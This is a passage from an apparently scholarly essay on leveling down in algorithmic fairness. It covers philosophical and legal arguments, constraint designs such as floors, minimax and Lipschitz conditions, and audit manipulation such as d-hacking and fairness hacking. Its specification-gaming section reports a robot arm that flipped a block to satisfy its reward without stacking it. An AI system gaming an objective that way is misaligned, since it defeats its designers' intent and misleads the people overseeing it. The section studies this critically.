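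Whether the duty permits leveling down depends on what the duty requires. Parfit describes one version in which people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. A hospital with that duty must find more cancers in Black patients, and missing more in white patients would do nothing to fulfill it. In another version, fairness requires that if some people get a good, everyone should. A hospital that could not offer everyone 85 percent recall might then have to withhold it from everyone. This version supports leveling down, but its defenders still have to explain why fulfilling the duty justifies missing 15 cancers.

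Someone might also want equality only as protection against favoritism. Parfit notes that if an honest attempt at equal distribution fails through no one's fault, a person with only this reason has no grounds for correcting the result. The lender with 200 applicants used a single cut-off and accurate scores, and its acceptance rates still differed by 30 percentage points. A duty to avoid favoritism would give the lender little reason to close that gap in either direction, but it would give more reason if the scores were biased.

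Sune Holm argued in 2022 that some parity criteria apply a principle of fairness proposed by the philosopher John Broome. Castro and Loi reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that Broome's principle requires equal chances for individuals, which the criteria do not provide. For example, after the lender levels down, it accepts 30 percent of each group, but it refuses everyone in A with a score of 0.6 and accepts everyone in B with that score. If the lender levels up instead, it still treats people with equal scores differently, since it accepts people in B at 0.3 and refuses people in A at 0.3, but nobody in A loses a loan as a result.

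### Four reasons against leveling down in machine learning

Mittelstadt and colleagues give four reasons to reject leveling down by classifiers:

- It harms the better-off group needlessly where performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, which can stigmatize them and weaken solidarity between groups.
- It wastes an opportunity to reduce long-standing inequalities, which is what equality law and fairness research are supposed to do.
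- It conflicts with most theories of distributive justice, including the pluralist, priority and sufficiency views.

The first reason is the strongest, but it depends on the decision. A higher rate is not always a benefit. Mammography screening, for example, can lead to unnecessary surgery, so flagging fewer women might benefit some of them. The objection to leveling down does not apply where a lower rate harms no one.

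The second reason comes largely from legal cases in which officials openly chose to take something away. A solver that moves a threshold has no attitude toward anyone, and the people refused as a result seldom learn why. The charge of unequal concern fits better when a team has seen each group's results and keeps the model anyway.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also quote a paper that endorses strict equality of errors because there is "no obvious reason" why some people should deserve more prediction errors than others. That is a fair objection to the original gap, but it doesn't justify adding errors for the people who had fewer, since they did nothing to deserve them either.

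O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, offers egalitarians a better argument. He holds that inequality is bad because it harms relations between people by stigmatizing those at the bottom, giving others power over them and encouraging servility. On this view, reducing inequality can help the worse off even if they gain nothing material. For this to justify a leveled-down classifier, the change would have to improve how people regard or treat one another. Ending a visible privilege might do that, but an unannounced fall in one group's recall seems unlikely to.

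### Closed pools and lost citizenship

Jackson, Mississippi, ran five public swimming pools, four for white people only and one for Black people. After three Black residents won a ruling that they had a right to desegregated facilities, the city closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth (Brake, 2004, *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off*). Black residents sued again, and in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) the US Supreme Court upheld the closures.

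When Jackson closed its pools, it formally treated everyone alike. Brake argues that this idea of equality is too narrow, because discrimination also injures people through what it expresses about them. She proposes asking whether leveling down is compatible with equal concern for the people who complained. Jackson's decision was incompatible with equal concern, since the city preferred no pools to pools that Black and white residents shared.

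Brake's lesser-known example is *Cazares v. Barber*. Elisa Cazares ranked first in her sophomore class at an Arizona high school. The school kept her out of the National Honor Society because she was pregnant, unmarried and not living with the father. She sued and won, and the school then canceled the induction ceremony and left the society. She was no better off, and other students could blame her for their loss. Brake calls the resulting choice a double bind, because someone who challenges discrimination risks making things worse for others without gaining anything.

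The Supreme Court leveled down in *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017). The case concerned children born abroad to unmarried parents, only one of whom was a US citizen. Under the law that applied to Luis Ramón Morales-Santana, an American father needed ten years' residence in the United States to pass on his citizenship, but an American mother needed only one. His father had missed the requirement by 20 days, and Morales-Santana faced deportation to the Dominican Republic. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the Court, held that the difference was unconstitutional. The Court then withdrew the one-year rule from mothers rather than extending it to fathers.

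The opinion acknowledged that extending a benefit is ordinarily the proper remedy, as Thomas (2019) points out in *Leveling Down Gender Equality*, but departed from that practice because it concluded that Congress would rather have kept the longer general rule than the exception for mothers. Thomas argues that courts should strongly presume in favor of leveling up. Huq (2022), in *The Discrete Charm of Leveling Down*, doubts that judges can usually discover what Congress would have wanted, because legislators rarely consider which of two rules should survive if the two cannot coexist. A solver that has to close a gap can similarly level up or down, and it selects whichever option benefits the lender more because the lender's gain is the only objective it has been given.

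### The case for keeping the option

In *The Ratchet Wreck*, Seidman (2020) finds that the Supreme Court has at different times held or implied that judges must level up, must level down, may do either, or should guess what Congress preferred. He traces the confusion to disagreement about what equality is for. He also thinks the demand for equality is meaningful only if leveling down is possible, perhaps because a right to equal treatment would become a right to the benefit itself if extending the benefit were the only permitted remedy. Jackson's residents, for example, would have had a right to swimming pools, which no court had recognized.

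This explains why a legal system might keep leveling down available, but it doesn't show that anyone should level down in a particular case. A hospital's patients have a strong claim to good screening that does not depend on what other patients receive.

Huq defends leveling down modestly, arguing that equality sometimes supports it but does not always require it. If leveling down were always suspect, he argues, a city could hardly ever withdraw a service it had provided. He thinks the problem in Jackson was the city's motive, since it closed its pools, where people of different races would have mixed undressed, but kept its golf courses open.

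Huq also points out that leveling up can harm other people. In 2020 the Supreme Court found it unconstitutional to ban automated calls to cell phones while exempting calls that collected debts owed to or backed by the government. Allowing all such calls would have restored equality but harmed everyone with a phone, so the Court banned the exempted calls too. Raising Black patients' recall to 85 percent in the cancer example likewise adds 35 false alarms, and leveling up the lender's acceptance rates adds 21 expected defaults. These harms may be a reason to leave some of the gap open, but not to worsen decisions for the other group.

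Huq then gives two theories of constitutional equality that would favor leveling down. In the first, the danger is that small groups will win special benefits from the state, so courts should strike those benefits down. Huq finds this implausible as an account of race in America and does not endorse it. The second theory aims to stop dominant groups from hoarding opportunities. For example, wealthy, mostly white districts can use zoning to keep out affordable housing, and with it the children who would otherwise attend their well-funded schools. If good schooling is scarce and helps to preserve a racial hierarchy, taking away some of that advantage may help end the hierarchy.

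### Removing an unjust advantage

Huq's school example is the strongest kind of case for leveling down, because an advantage for one competitor puts others at a disadvantage. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a similar argument about college sports, where men's programs have often received far more money than women's. Few colleges could afford to raise every program to that level, so reaching a fair baseline may require cutting the men's funding.

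Some philosophers extend the case for leveling down to positional goods such as education, whose value to one person depends partly on how much others have. If employers hire the best-educated applicant, worse schooling for the rich improves everyone else's chances, so even someone who holds the priority view would have a reason to level down. *Priority and Position* disputes that education and wealth are positional in the way this argument requires. It adds that leveling them down may defeat the purpose by reducing the value of what the worse off have.

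Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies one person's loss by another's gain, so it defends transfers more than leveling down in the strict sense, where no one gains. In cancer screening, at least when the hospital has enough follow-up appointments, missing a white patient's tumor does not make a Black patient healthier.

Lending is less clear-cut. If applicants from A and B bid for the same houses, refusing mortgages to 30 people in A could lower prices for the 30 people in B who get mortgages. To rely on this, a lender would need evidence that the groups compete and that the price effect is large enough to matter. The 70 people in B whom it still refuses would gain nothing. If the aim is to help B's members buy homes, lending to more of them is far more direct.

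A model also has no information about which advantages are unjust. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that a classifier normally does not even represent how much of a resource is available, so it cannot determine whether one group's loss makes room for another's gain. People would have to establish this before choosing a suitable constraint.

### Leveling down as pressure

In late March 2004, while gay and lesbian couples were challenging Oregon's marriage law, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the law's validity was settled. No couple gained the right to marry from this temporary halt, but Brake thinks it passes her test because the county meant to hasten marriage equality and gay and lesbian residents understood it that way.

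Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly lower a model's performance for the better-served group, denying a company the accurate model it wants until the model also works well for everyone else. The company would face the most pressure if that group contained most of its customers, or the most powerful ones.

The leveling down that fairness methods produce has almost none of these features. Nobody announces it, and it lasts as long as the model stays in use. The team often does not know it has happened. A report that the gap has closed may even reduce the pressure to improve the model.

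Leveling down also gives the lender little reason to find a better solution, because a solver levels down when every other way of equalizing acceptance rates would cost the lender more. Meanwhile, people in group A who would have repaid go without loans.

A hospital could follow Benton County by announcing that it will not use the cancer system for anyone until it works as well for Black patients as for white patients. This is still leveling down if the system would have found cancers that doctors miss. It might be justified if the repair will be quick and existing screening is nearly as good. But waiting is more dangerous here than it was for couples who could marry later, because a cancer missed in the meantime may be untreatable by the time anyone finds it. Secretly making the system worse for white patients would carry the same danger without putting any public pressure on the developer.

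The tactic suits lending better, since applicants can usually try another lender or wait. A bank could openly delay a new automated loan service for everyone while it collects better data on group B, and set a date for reviewing the decision. Such a delay would not justify a model that keeps refusing good applicants in group A after the bank has stopped trying to serve group B better.

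## Which changes to the constraint prevent these outcomes, and at what cost?

A solver levels down because refusing people in the better-off group helps satisfy an equality constraint. One way to prevent this is to stop requiring equality. Others keep the requirement but restrict which people a decision maker may choose.

### A floor for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate constraint, a floor that every group's rate must reach. For acceptance rates, the constraint is:

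P(D = 1 | G = g) ≥ r, for every group g

Refusing someone in A never helps the lender reach a floor, so a solver that maximizes gain will not refuse anyone in A to meet one. The table shows the most profitable solutions for the lender with 200 applicants, which gains 42 with no constraint.

| Constraint | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parity | 30 | 30 | 36 |
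| Floor of 45% | 60 | 45 | 36 |
| Floor of 60% | 60 | 60 | 30 |

The 45 percent floor costs the lender 6, the same as exact parity, but nobody in A loses a loan and 15 more people in B get one. A 15-point gap between the groups remains.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compared the two kinds of constraint on the Adult census data. They changed the share of men and women who received a positive prediction by giving each group a separate offset, and tried many combinations of offsets. They discarded every classifier that was both less accurate and less fair than another. When they measured fairness by the gap in positive prediction rates, the better-off group's rate kept falling as the gap closed. When they measured it by the minimum rate, the worse-off group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, which did not fall, and then both rose together. They found the same patterns for the true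 negative rate.

A high enough floor can bring the gap down to any given size or below, but it usually loses more accuracy than limiting the gap directly. A lower floor can lose less. In one comparison, parity raised women's rate of positive predictions and lowered men's. A floor set at the rate women reached under parity did not change men's rate and kept more accuracy than parity. These results come from the training data, because noise in the test data would have made the curves harder to read. They show which solutions each constraint selects, but not how well those solutions work for new people.

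### Which rate, and how high?

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "leveling up" is not a single criterion, because someone still has to choose which rate gets a floor. Suppose the lender must reach 75 percent precision in each group, and A already meets this but B is at 70 percent. To raise B's precision, the lender has to refuse 10 of the 20 people in B who have a 0.6 chance of repaying, so a floor meant to help B reduces the number of loans B gets.

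A minimum precision may also be impossible to achieve. Goethals and colleagues note that a decision maker can always level up acceptance rates by accepting more of the disadvantaged group. Leveling up recall may require accepting the whole group if the classifier ranks its members badly. Leveling up precision can be impossible because even the best selection from the group may fall below the required precision.

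The toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) lets developers set minimum acceptance rates, recall or precision. One of its examples requires recall of at least 70 percent for every group in a set of skin photographs. The toolkit can also strictly require leveling up in addition to ordinary parity. If the lender had to reach parity without lowering either group's acceptance rate, it would have to accept 60 people from each group.

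How high to set the floor is a separate decision. Goethals and colleagues argue that even a hospital that regards missed cancers as a harm should not send everyone for follow-up tests, because unnecessary tests also do harm and hospitals have limited resources. They suggest that the people responsible agree on an acceptable level for each group, as they often already do for a screening test as a whole.

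When the number of places is fixed, setting the floor as high as possible makes the groups equal, as it did when the lender had only 90 loans to give. For such cases, Goethals and colleagues held the number of acceptances constant and compared precision before and after equalizing the groups. Averaged over all possible numbers of acceptances, equalizing acceptance rates lowered precision by 2.5 percentage points on the Adult data, 6.9 on photographs of celebrities and 0.1 on skin photographs. Equalizing recall lowered precision by at most 1.4 points on any of their six data sets. Precision fell less when the disadvantaged group was small, because fewer places had to move from one group to the other.

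### Filling the places at random

A minimum acceptance rate does not restrict which applicants the lender accepts. The lender can still reach 60 percent in group B by lottery, even though most of those borrowers will default. A minimum for the whole group also does not protect its subgroups unless they have minimums of their own.

A solver with accurate scores would avoid the lottery, but a lender with too little data to tell B's applicants apart can only choose at random. Under exact parity, that lender accepted 30 people from each group. A floor of 60 percent prevents this leveling down but makes careless selection worse, because the lender must now accept 60 people from B, which doubles the expected number of defaults there.

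Adding a 50 percent floor on precision would rule out the lottery, because only selecting B's 60 highest scorers would reach that level. The lender would then have to learn to tell B's applicants apart. However, whoever set this floor would need to know that 50 percent was achievable. At 55 percent, no selection of 60 people from B would satisfy both floors.

### Minimizing the worst group's loss

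Minimax fairness also drops the demand for equality. It selects the model whose worst result for any group is as good as possible:

minimize, over all models, the largest of the groups' average losses

The loss is usually the error rate or a smoother measure of prediction error. Closely related methods accept only models on the Pareto frontier, where no other available model lowers one group's loss without raising another's.

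Suppose a hospital has to use one model for everybody and can choose from four.

| Model | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | On the Pareto frontier? | Which rule selects it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 28% | Yes | Highest accuracy, if the groups are the same size |
| 2 | 15% | 22% | Yes | Minimax regret |
| 3 | 18% | 20% | Yes | Minimax |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | No | Equal error rates |

Model 4 levels down, because models 2 and 3 are better for both groups. Minimax regret compares each group's loss with the lowest loss that any model achieves for that group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) shows how such rules lead to different points on the same frontier, and proposes another rule that maximizes the smallest relative improvement for any group.

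Being on the frontier guarantees little by itself. Model 1 is on it despite making more than three times as many errors in B as in A.

The guarantee also covers only the loss that the method measures. The lender's unconstrained rule already minimizes the expected error rate in each group, at 23 percent in A and 22 percent in B. Minimax therefore changes nothing, even though the lender accepts twice as many people from A. *Maximin Relative Improvement* describes the general case, in which a decision maker can lower each group's loss independently. The frontier is then a single point, and all of these rules select it. Goethals and colleagues similarly contrast minimax methods, which treat inaccuracy as the only harm, with floors, which can apply to recall or acceptance.

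Researchers also use "Pareto frontier" for the best trade-offs between a decision maker's gain and the gap between groups. Rules on that frontier can still level down. The lender's refusal of 30 people in A is on the frontier because no other rule closes the gap with a smaller loss to the lender. A method described as Pareto-optimal may therefore either guard against leveling down or do it efficiently.

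### Choosing the fairest point on the frontier

Tanji and colleagues, who found that an ordinary fairness penalty led to inefficient models, offer an alternative called BADR (Bilevel Adaptive Rescalarization). It solves two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is to train a model to minimize a weighted sum of the groups' losses, which keeps it on the frontier. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to minimize a chosen measure of unfairness. The weights can differ between groups but not between qualified and unqualified members of the same group, because weighting those members differently could take the model off the frontier.

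The experiments compared BADR with minimax fairness and with simpler ways of weighting the groups. The classification tests used 102 samples of US data on employment and commuting, divided by sex, and measured how differently the model treated similar people. The regression tests predicted quantities such as grades and crime rates, and measured departures from demographic parity.

| Method | Accuracy | Unfairness, classification | Prediction error, regression | Unfairness, regression |
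|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each group | 76.4% | 0.343 | 2.51 | 1.097 |
| Minimax fairness | 76.3% | 0.337 | 2.53 | 1.073 |
| BADR | 76.3% | 0.295 | 2.56 | 0.867 |

Compared with equal weights, BADR reduced unfairness by 14 percent in classification and 21 percent in regression. Accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points, and prediction error rose by about 2 percent. In the classification tests, unfairness varied less between methods than across samples, but the comparison is still informative because every method ran on the same data.

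BADR reduces unfairness only as far as the frontier allows, so a gap can remain. Its guarantee also requires losses with a single lowest point, as in logistic regression. The worst cases of leveling down have appeared in large neural networks, which do not meet this condition. Reweighting the groups would probably have little effect on a network that already fits almost every training label.

### Keeping the order within each group

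The decision maker can prevent cherry-picking more directly by giving each group its own threshold on a calibrated score and accepting people from the top down. This rules out filling group B's places with its weakest applicants and holding lotteries between people with different scores.

Favier and Calders proved that under demographic parity or equal opportunity, at least one optimal solution already preserves the order, so requiring this doesn't make the best achievable result worse. They see this as a reason to train a well-calibrated classifier and then set thresholds, instead of using a more complex method that is harder to interpret.

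Under other constraints, the decision maker may have to give up exact equality. In the predictive parity example, the solver matched A's precision of 60 percent by rejecting 60 of B's strongest applicants. If it must accept stronger applicants first, B's precision cannot fall below 76 percent. Allowing this 16-point gap would raise the gain from B from 5 to 29, even if the solver accepted everyone in the group.

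Under equalized odds, by contrast, banning cherry-picking while still requiring exact equality can turn a partial leveling down into a complete one. In the example where the score was more informative about A, a lottery in A reduced the lender's gain from 120 to 80. If the lender may not pass over higher scorers, the two groups' rates match only when it accepts everybody or nobody, and its gain is zero either way.

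Order-preserving thresholds do not prevent leveling down under parity either. The lender that refuses everyone in A at 0.6 is using a higher threshold for A. If the required rate is high, these thresholds also do not stop a lender from accepting too many people who will default.

### When the score has the order wrong

A threshold preserves the true order only if the score ranks each group's members correctly, and calibration does not ensure a correct ranking. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) argues that screening with a calibrated classifier can be unfair to qualified members of a group. The following invented example shows how.

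| Score | People in A | Qualified in A | People in B | Qualified in B | Qualified overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90 | 57 (63%) | 10 | 3 (30%) | 60% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 44 (49%) | 10 | 6 (60%) | 50% |

The score is calibrated for the population as a whole, but in B the people with the lower score are twice as likely to be qualified. An employer that interviews only people who score 0.6 would unknowingly pass over the half of B that is more likely to be qualified.

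Okati and colleagues propose also requiring scores to be monotonic within each group, so that a higher score never means a lower chance of being qualified. Their algorithm changes a calibrated classifier as little as possible to achieve this. Here, merging the two scores into 0.55 would be enough. The employer could then no longer distinguish between these 200 people, and might have to interview more of them to find enough good candidates. In their tests on US census data, both effects were often small.

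### The legal difficulty

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires using group membership in decisions, which Wilms and Heitz note may be illegal. The offsets that Mittelstadt and colleagues used to enforce floors raise the same problem.

Wilms and Heitz also note that the law can require a decision maker to look for a less discriminatory alternative. Their analysis of the best trade-offs between gain and fairness could help a court judge whether one exists. Estimating these trade-offs requires only the distribution of scores in each group and a search over every combination of thresholds, of which there were four million in one example. But the calculation assumes that decisions may depend on group membership, so it could produce a rule with the same gain and a smaller gap that the decision maker is not allowed to use.

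Withholding group membership from the model does not solve the problem, because the model may then sort people by irrelevant features such as hair length. In one case, a model rejected women with short hair.

### Treating similar people similarly

*Fairness Through Awareness* starts from individuals instead of groups. It requires a similarity metric, which gives every pair of people x and y a distance d(x, y) between 0, for people who are alike for the purpose of the decision, and 1, for people who are completely different. Decisions can be partly random, so each person x has a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x). The Lipschitz condition requires that:

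D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair x and y

Here D is the statistical distance between two distributions. For yes-or-no decisions, it is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes.

The decision maker then minimizes its expected loss subject to this condition. Because the loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. It has one constraint for every pair of people, or 19,900 constraints for the lender's 200 applicants.

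Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores. The lender's ordinary rule breaks the condition because it always accepts applicants who score 0.6 and never accepts those who score 0.3, even though the distance between them is only 0.3.

| Score | Chance of a loan with no constraint | Most profitable chance under the Lipschitz condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 80% |
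| 0.6 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

The lender's expected gain falls from 42 to 26.6. The lender can no longer make sharply different decisions about similar people, but it now refuses a fifth of its best applicants.

Under this condition, people with the same score have the same chance whichever group they belong to. The lender therefore cannot level down by refusing A's applicants at 0.6 while accepting B's, or give B a bad record by choosing badly only among B's applicants. But the condition only limits how much two people's chances can differ, so the more qualified person need not have the better chance.

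The gap between the groups also remains, with the lender accepting 43 percent of A and 24 percent of B. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap the condition allows equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, the average distance that B's members would have to move for their scores to match A's. Here that distance is 0.19, so the lender's 19-point gap is as wide as the condition permits. When two groups are alike, the condition brings their acceptance rates close together without a separate parity requirement.

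### How a hostile company can still discriminate

The condition gives little protection when the groups are very different. Showing the insulting advertisement to people with low scores satisfies the condition if the metric treats those people as very different from everyone else. Dwork and colleagues call a company that uses this tactic an "anti-S" vendor, where S is the protected group. If the lender showed the advertisement to everyone with a score of 0.1, it would reach 40 percent of B and 20 percent of A.

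Requiring parity as well would protect B from this, but it can make the constraints too strict. If people with the same score must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, the lender's most profitable way to reach parity is to refuse everyone. Dwork and colleagues found the same problem in an example where the only remaining solutions treated everybody identically.

They therefore suggest a variant called "fair affirmative action", which requires parity but applies the Lipschitz condition only within each group. It has two steps:

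1. Match each member of B to members of A, moving people as short a distance as possible, so that B as a whole covers A evenly and similar members of B have similar matches.
2. Solve the linear program for A alone, counting the decision maker's losses on both groups. Each member of B then gets the same chances as their matches in A.

The short distances discourage a company from favoring the wrong members of B, because the matching tends to pair strong applicants with strong ones.

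Leveling down is still possible. For simplicity, suppose the lender matches people by rank and ignores the condition within each group. B's 30 highest scorers then match A's 30 people at 0.9, and B's 30 people at 0.3 match A's 30 people at 0.6. Accepting the first 60 people adds 36 to the gain. Accepting the next 60 would add 6 from A but lose 12 on B, so the lender accepts only 30 people from each group, as it does under ordinary parity.

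This result would change if the program left out the lender's losses on the protected group, here B. Dwork and colleagues mention this option, for instance for when the lender knows little about that group. The lender would then choose as if only A existed and accept 60 people from it, and B's 60 highest scorers would also get loans. This costs the lender 12 instead of 6, but nobody in A loses a loan.

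### Why the similarity metric is the hard part

All of these results depend on the metric. If the lender multiplied the distances between scores by 10/3, people at 0.6 and 0.3 would count as completely different. Its ordinary rule would then satisfy the condition at no cost, and the condition would not help people near the threshold.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying a metric is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want the metric to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply it. Credit scores and combinations of grades and test results already serve as rough metrics. But if B's records understate its members' reliability, a metric based on credit scores requires the lender to treat a reliable person in B like a less reliable person in A.

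Machine learning can help estimate distances within a group. Comparing people from different groups may take human judgment, and disputes about discrimination arise over these comparisons. Experts could not compare every pair on a large scale, since 10,000 people form about 50 million pairs. Dwork and colleagues leave open how few comparisons would be enough. They also consider adjusting the metric so that the strongest members of each group count as similar, on the view that unequal opportunities have hidden some people's potential. This would make parity easier to satisfy but build a contested moral judgment into the metric.

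### Comparing and combining the repairs

The last column of the table gives the reduction in the lender's gain of 42.

| Repair | Leveling down | Accepting unqualified people | Cherry-picking | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on acceptance rates | Prevents it | Can require more of it | Permits it | 6 for a floor of 45%, 12 for 60% |
| Minimax and Pareto methods | Prevent it for the loss they measure | Discourage it, because it adds errors | Discourage it, because it adds errors | None, but the gap in acceptance stays at 30 points |
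| Parity with order-preserving thresholds | Permits it | Prevents random or lowest-first selection, but not too high a rate | Prevents it if the score ranks people correctly | 6 |
| Lipschitz condition | Gives no reason for it | Prevents careless selection in one group only | Permits it, because decisions are partly random | 15.4 or nothing, depending on the metric |
| Fair affirmative action | Prevents it only if the program leaves out losses on B | Discourages choosing the wrong people | Limits differences between similar people | 6 or 12, matching by rank |

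The most practical combination is a floor with order-preserving thresholds, because the floor removes the reason to level down and the thresholds prevent cherry-picking. With a floor of 45 percent, the lender would accept the 60 people it already wanted from A and the 45 highest scorers from B, for a gain of 36. It would still need a score that ranks B's members correctly and permission to use group membership.

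Under this combination, the 15 extra loans could still help or harm the people who get them. All 15 have a score of 0.3. If the score is right, 10 or 11 of them will default, and the 15 will lose an average of 82.5 credit-score points each, using Liu and colleagues' figures. A lower floor would then be better for them. If biased records have made the score too low, most of them may repay, and the lender should accept more people like them. The lender can find out which is true only by lending to some of these applicants and recording who repays.

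## Is this specification gaming when the optimizer is so simple?

The lender's solver satisfies demographic parity by rejecting 30 good applicants in group A, which helps no one in group B. AI researchers call results like this specification gaming, although most of their examples come from systems that learn by trial and error, while the lender's solver only adjusts two thresholds.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of the roughly 60 examples they had collected, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

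The definition doesn't require intelligence or intent. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behavior to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The lender's solver can therefore qualify if its decisions meet the constraint as written, defeat the constraint's purpose, and were found by optimization. The definition leaves the last condition implicit, but without it, decisions that met the first two by accident would also count.

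### Optimal solutions and merely permitted ones

Leveling down, accepting unqualified people and cherry-picking can all satisfy a constraint exactly while defeating its purpose, if the purpose is to help people whom the original decisions treated badly. Optimization finds these solutions in some cases but not in others.

A degenerate solution is optimal if no other way of satisfying the constraint would be more profitable for the decision maker. A solver will find such a solution even if nobody intends it. If a more profitable way exists, the degenerate solution is merely permitted. A solver with accurate scores will reject it, so it occurs only if someone is careless or hostile.

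| Degenerate solution | Status | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing 30 people in A at 0.6 to equalize acceptance rates | Optimal | The solver raises A's threshold |
| Accepting B's 30 people at 0.3, when A is four times as large | Optimal | The solver lowers B's threshold |
| Refusing 60 of a group's 80 strongest applicants to equalize precision | Optimal | The solver searches over whom to accept |
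| Picking B's borrowers at random because everyone in B has the same score | Optimal, given those scores | The lender has too little data |
| Picking B's borrowers at random despite having accurate scores | Merely permitted | Someone is careless |
| Picking B's lowest scorers | Merely permitted | Someone is hostile |

Accepting unqualified people can thus be optimal or merely permitted, depending on the scores and group sizes. Cherry-picking can also be either. Favier and Calders' theorem shows that it can be optimal under predictive parity, while under demographic parity a solver that can use group membership never needs it.

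Whether a solution counts as specification gaming also depends on whose objective one considers. Picking weak candidates costs a bank money but may suit a recruiter who only has to fill an interview quota. The sham interviews that Wells Fargo employees described would pass all three tests if one treats the managers as the optimizers.

It is harder to say whether image classifiers that become worse for both groups are examples of specification gaming. Zietlow and colleagues explained that a large network can fit its training data so well that a fairness penalty is already close to zero. If so, the damaged network is not the best solution to the problem its developers wrote down, and the damage looks more like failed training than gaming. But a team that trains many versions and keeps the one with the smallest gap is also optimizing, and can end up selecting the damaged network.

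### Choosing a model that looks fair

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) study this kind of search by developers. The term is short for discrimination-hacking and alludes to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports one that appears statistically significant. In d-hacking, a developer selects a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, but the result does not hold on other data. This can be deliberate or inadvertent.

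To show how easily it could happen, they trained four kinds of model on mortgage data from Boston, using Fairlearn to reduce the difference in acceptance rates between men and women. They repeated the training ten times, with a different split into training and test data each time. The table shows the gap on the test data, in percentage points.

| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one of the ten |
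|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair model on average, but it looked like the fairest on one split of the data. On a set of German credit records, it again had the largest average gap, 9.2 points, but its gap on one split was only 0.8 points.

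A change of population can have a similar effect. When Black and colleagues trained and tested the models on data from Suffolk County, which contains Boston, the random forest had the smallest gap, at 1.0 point. In a more rural part of the Boston area, its gap was 5.9 points, larger than the support vector machine's 2.7. Logistic regression's gap grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points.

D-hacking meets the criteria for specification gaming if the specification is "show a small gap on test data" and the purpose is fair treatment of future applicants. It differs from leveling down in that the gap returns once the model is in use. The experiments show that developers could easily be misled or mislead others, but they don't measure how often this happens. Averaging over several splits of the data would have exposed the problem in both data sets. Black and colleagues also want developers to register their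 fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run.

### Choosing a test that the model passes

An organization facing an audit can leave the model unchanged and search for a favorable way to measure it. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways of doing this.

In inter-metric fairness hacking, an organization tries several fairness measures and reports only one that gives the answer it wants. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on a US medical survey to predict how much care people use, then applied 12 measures to it. Four indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people, so someone could use the same model to argue for either conclusion.

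Meding and Hagendorff call the COMPAS dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered ProPublica's finding of racial bias by pointing out that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both findings can be true because the groups' base rates differ. Meding and Hagendorff acknowledge that they cannot say either side chose its measure dishonestly, so COMPAS is a better example of why fairness hacking is possible than of anyone doing it.

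Intra-metric fairness hacking keeps one measure but changes which attributes the analysis covers. In the medical data, the gap between Black and white people in true positive rates was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. The survey had 134 yes-or-no attributes, and testing them all would probably produce some gaps by chance. A standard correction for 134 tests widened the interval to between −9.3 and 33.4, so the gap was no longer statistically significant. The correction sensibly guards against false alarms, but a company could exploit it to hide a racial gap by testing many attributes that nobody cares about. Meding and Hagendorff therefore recommend choosing the attributes before looking at the data and justifying the choice of measure.

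### Lowering an error rate by enlarging the pool

Someone who controls which people enter a system can also change its error rates without changing any existing decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors starting to enforce minor drug laws in a way that mostly affects Black people. Suppose the newly arrested people pose little risk of violence, so courts release them before trial. The courts detain as many harmless Black defendants as before, but the total number of harmless Black defendants grows, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls. The courts would then look fairer when Black and white defendants are compared, although no detained person has gone free and more Black people have been arrested.

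The lender with 200 applicants could do something similar on purpose. It expects to accept 15 of the 47 unqualified people in A and 9 of the 66 in B, which gives false positive rates of 32 and 14 percent. If it had to equalize these rates by moving thresholds, the cheapest way would be to refuse about 21 people in A at 0.6, at a cost of 4.3. Instead, it could advertise to people in A who have no chance of repaying, attract 63 of them and refuse them all. A's false positive rate would then be 15 out of 110, the same as B's, and the lender would pay only for the advertising. If it attracted 100 such applicants instead of 63, it would satisfy demographic parity, because it would accept 60 of 200 people in A and 30 of 100 in B.

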